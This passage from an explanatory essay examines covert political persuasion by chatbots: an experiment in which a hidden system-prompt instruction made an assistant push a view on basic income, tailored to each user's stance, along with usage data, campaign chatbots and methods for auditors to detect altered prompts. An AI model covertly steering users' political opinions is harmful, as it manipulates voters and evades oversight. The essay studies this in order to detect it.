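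Other features of the experiment could have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and neither model had special training in persuasion. Participants had used the assistant for only a month beforehand, whereas many people have used ChatGPT or Claude for years. They had also consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which could have put them on guard. The experiment did not test a chatbot that draws on slanted sources, which a company could also deploy.

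The randomized participants were also more Democratic than registered voters in the three states (52% compared with 39%) and more likely to have voted in 2022 (61% compared with 48%). Velez and colleagues suggest that politically engaged people are the hardest to persuade, so a less engaged group might have been persuaded more. But that group might also have talked less about topics that gave the chatbot a chance to persuade them.

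The design does not test the wide range between one passing sentence and a full debate. For example, a chatbot could answer every political question at normal length but choose its facts to favour one side. That would be much harder to spot than Grok's monologues and would deliver far more argument than the covert instruction did. Nobody has yet run a long experiment on this, and how much it could persuade people depends on how often they ask political questions.

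### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

Most conversations with chatbots have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week in late September:

| Type of conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
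| Breaking Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% |

The last two rows represent about 25 and 5 conversations in the sample, so those shares are rough. On the app that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations during the treatment period were about the midterms, which is close to the figure for Claude.

Other chatbots may attract more political questions. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of questions to Grok and ChatGPT conversations donated by users. Between 5% and 18% were political, depending on the dataset. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for a judgment.

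Interest also rises sharply as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share six weeks earlier. In the weeks before the 2024 vote, election-related activity reached just over 1% of use across Anthropic's products, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*.

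Measuring political use as a share of conversations can make it look rarer than it is. If someone has 200 conversations in a season and asks about the election once, that is only 0.5% of their conversations, but it may come just before they fill in their ballot. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey that counts people instead, in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If about half of adults use chatbots, that is roughly one user in six.

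People most often want advice on the races they know least about. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh the options or help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures. David Rand, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked an AI which candidates best matched his values, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Friends who followed local politics agreed with his choices, though Rand warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases.

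A hidden instruction would be most likely to work in a conversation like that one, because the voter raises the subject, wants a recommendation, and may have no party label or earlier opinion to rely on. The basic income experiment provides little evidence about such cases, because its assistant had to find its own chances to bring up the subject and make its argument in a sentence or two.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

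Campaigns have the opposite problem from chatbot companies. They can argue openly for a candidate, but first they have to get voters to reply.

During the 2026 midterms, a growing number of US campaigns used language models to text with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The campaigns supplied approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them though he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to let residents block new data centres. He said the texts were another way to make people feel listened to.

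Few voters replied, at least to one campaign whose figures Tadepalli cites. Only 1.7% of those it targeted responded, and 10–20% of these stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters, that means 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Suppose the chatbot won over one in ten of the people who replied, which would be a good result even in a survey experiment. The campaign would gain

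> 100,000 × 0.017 × 0.10 = 170 votes

or 0.17% of the people it texted. The true gain could well be smaller, because people who answer a campaign's texts often support it already. On the other hand, texts are cheap, and reminding supporters to vote may be a better use of such a chatbot than arguing with opponents.

### Are missing effects reassuring?

Tadepalli sees the low reply rate as part of a pattern. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. If those messages had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from 2024. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread,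 and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The polling argument is weak because polls miss for many reasons, and an error of four points would hide a real effect of half a point. Results from AI-generated advertisements measure the effect of advertising, so they are limited evidence about conversations. The influence operations are better evidence, because their operators had a strong motive and no scruples and still failed to attract an audience. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and those operations used models that are now very old.

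Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that AI probably does not yet beat professionals at persuasion outside experiments, but that it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current systems are. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people. Short conversations about policy don't measure these abilities, and a chatbot that is good at them might keep people talking without anyone paying them.

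The disagreement is mostly about whether attention will remain scarce. Simon expects scarce attention to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, and Velez and colleagues cite older research showing that many people avoid political content when they have a choice. The opposing case is that people already give chatbots their attention for other reasons and increasingly consult them about elections, which the jump on Election Day supports. Velez and colleagues also expect opportunities for persuasion to grow, and say that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

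A rough calculation shows how close the election would have to be. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, an overt conversation raised a candidate's stated vote by up to about 2 pp over people's earlier answers. Suppose covert persuasion is a tenth as strong, as it was for basic income, and 40% of voters use the chatbot in question. The candidate's share of the vote would rise by

> 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08 pp

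and the lead over the rival by twice that. Only an extremely tight race would turn on it. The effect could be several times larger in a local contest where voters ask the chatbot for advice, and larger still if the company argued openly.

The evidence is fairly reassuring about a restrained instruction to persuade in a general-purpose assistant, but much less reassuring about slanted answers to people who ask how to vote. The practical question is whether anyone outside the company would notice such instructions.

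### How outsiders could detect a changed prompt

Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it without seeing the system prompt. Velez and colleagues propose independent audits that repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political.

Their own instruction would have been easy to catch this way. In the final test before launch, it led the assistant to mention basic income in about 26% of conversations on average. With ten similar opening messages, an auditor would have seen at least one mention with a probability of

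> 1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 95%

An ordinary assistant may also bring up basic income, so a single mention doesn't prove that an assistant has hidden instructions. But people in the covert group averaged 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, compared with about 0.01 among people with the unmodified assistant.

Detecting a slant in answers to political questions takes more work. Suppose a chatbot's answers about a ballot measure normally favour it half of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d, an auditor needs roughly

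> n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

answers before the change and the same number after it, where p is the starting share. With p = 0.5, a shift of 10 percentage points needs 400 answers each time, and a shift of 5 points needs 1,600. Software can collect that many in an afternoon. Judging which way each answer leans is harder, and the auditor would need to check that the judge is not itself biased.

The auditor also has to guess which topic a hidden instruction targets. Someone who tracks 100 issues at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about five false alarms in each round even if nothing has changed. Retesting the flagged issues with new questions would remove most of these. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad push to the left or right would be easier to find because it would change answers on many topics at once.

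An instruction that depends on the user is harder to detect. In the basic income experiment, the assistant argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor who averaged over both groups could miss the slant, and one who used a blank account might never trigger it. Auditors would need test accounts with stated opinions and a history of ordinary conversations. They would also have to test often, since the change to Grok lasted only hours and a monthly audit would almost certainly have missed it.

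Some of the tools needed to detect chatbot persuasion already exist. Bode and Groome describe a project by Kevin Greene at Princeton that checks what chatbots tell people about how, when and where to vote. Accuracy was mostly about 92–95%, but it was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so an audit in one language can miss problems in another. The project tests accuracy rather than persuasion, but repeating a fixed set of questions over time would work for both.

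A chatbot's answers can also change for innocent reasons, such as a new model or a different search engine. Publishing system prompts would help auditors distinguish these changes from the effects of deliberate edits. After the South Africa incident, xAI said it would post Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team. A published prompt is useful only if it is the one in use, and it would not reveal a slant the company had added through training. Comparing the published prompt with the chatbot's behaviour can partly check for both problems.

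Auditors could learn more from real conversations than from test questions. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR, analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude through a tool designed to protect users' privacy. With similar access, researchers could check whether a chatbot keeps bringing up one policy in conversations about budgeting or job applications, including conversations with long-standing users, whom test accounts can't imitate. But the company decides who gets that access, and a company hiding an instruction would have a strong reason to refuse.
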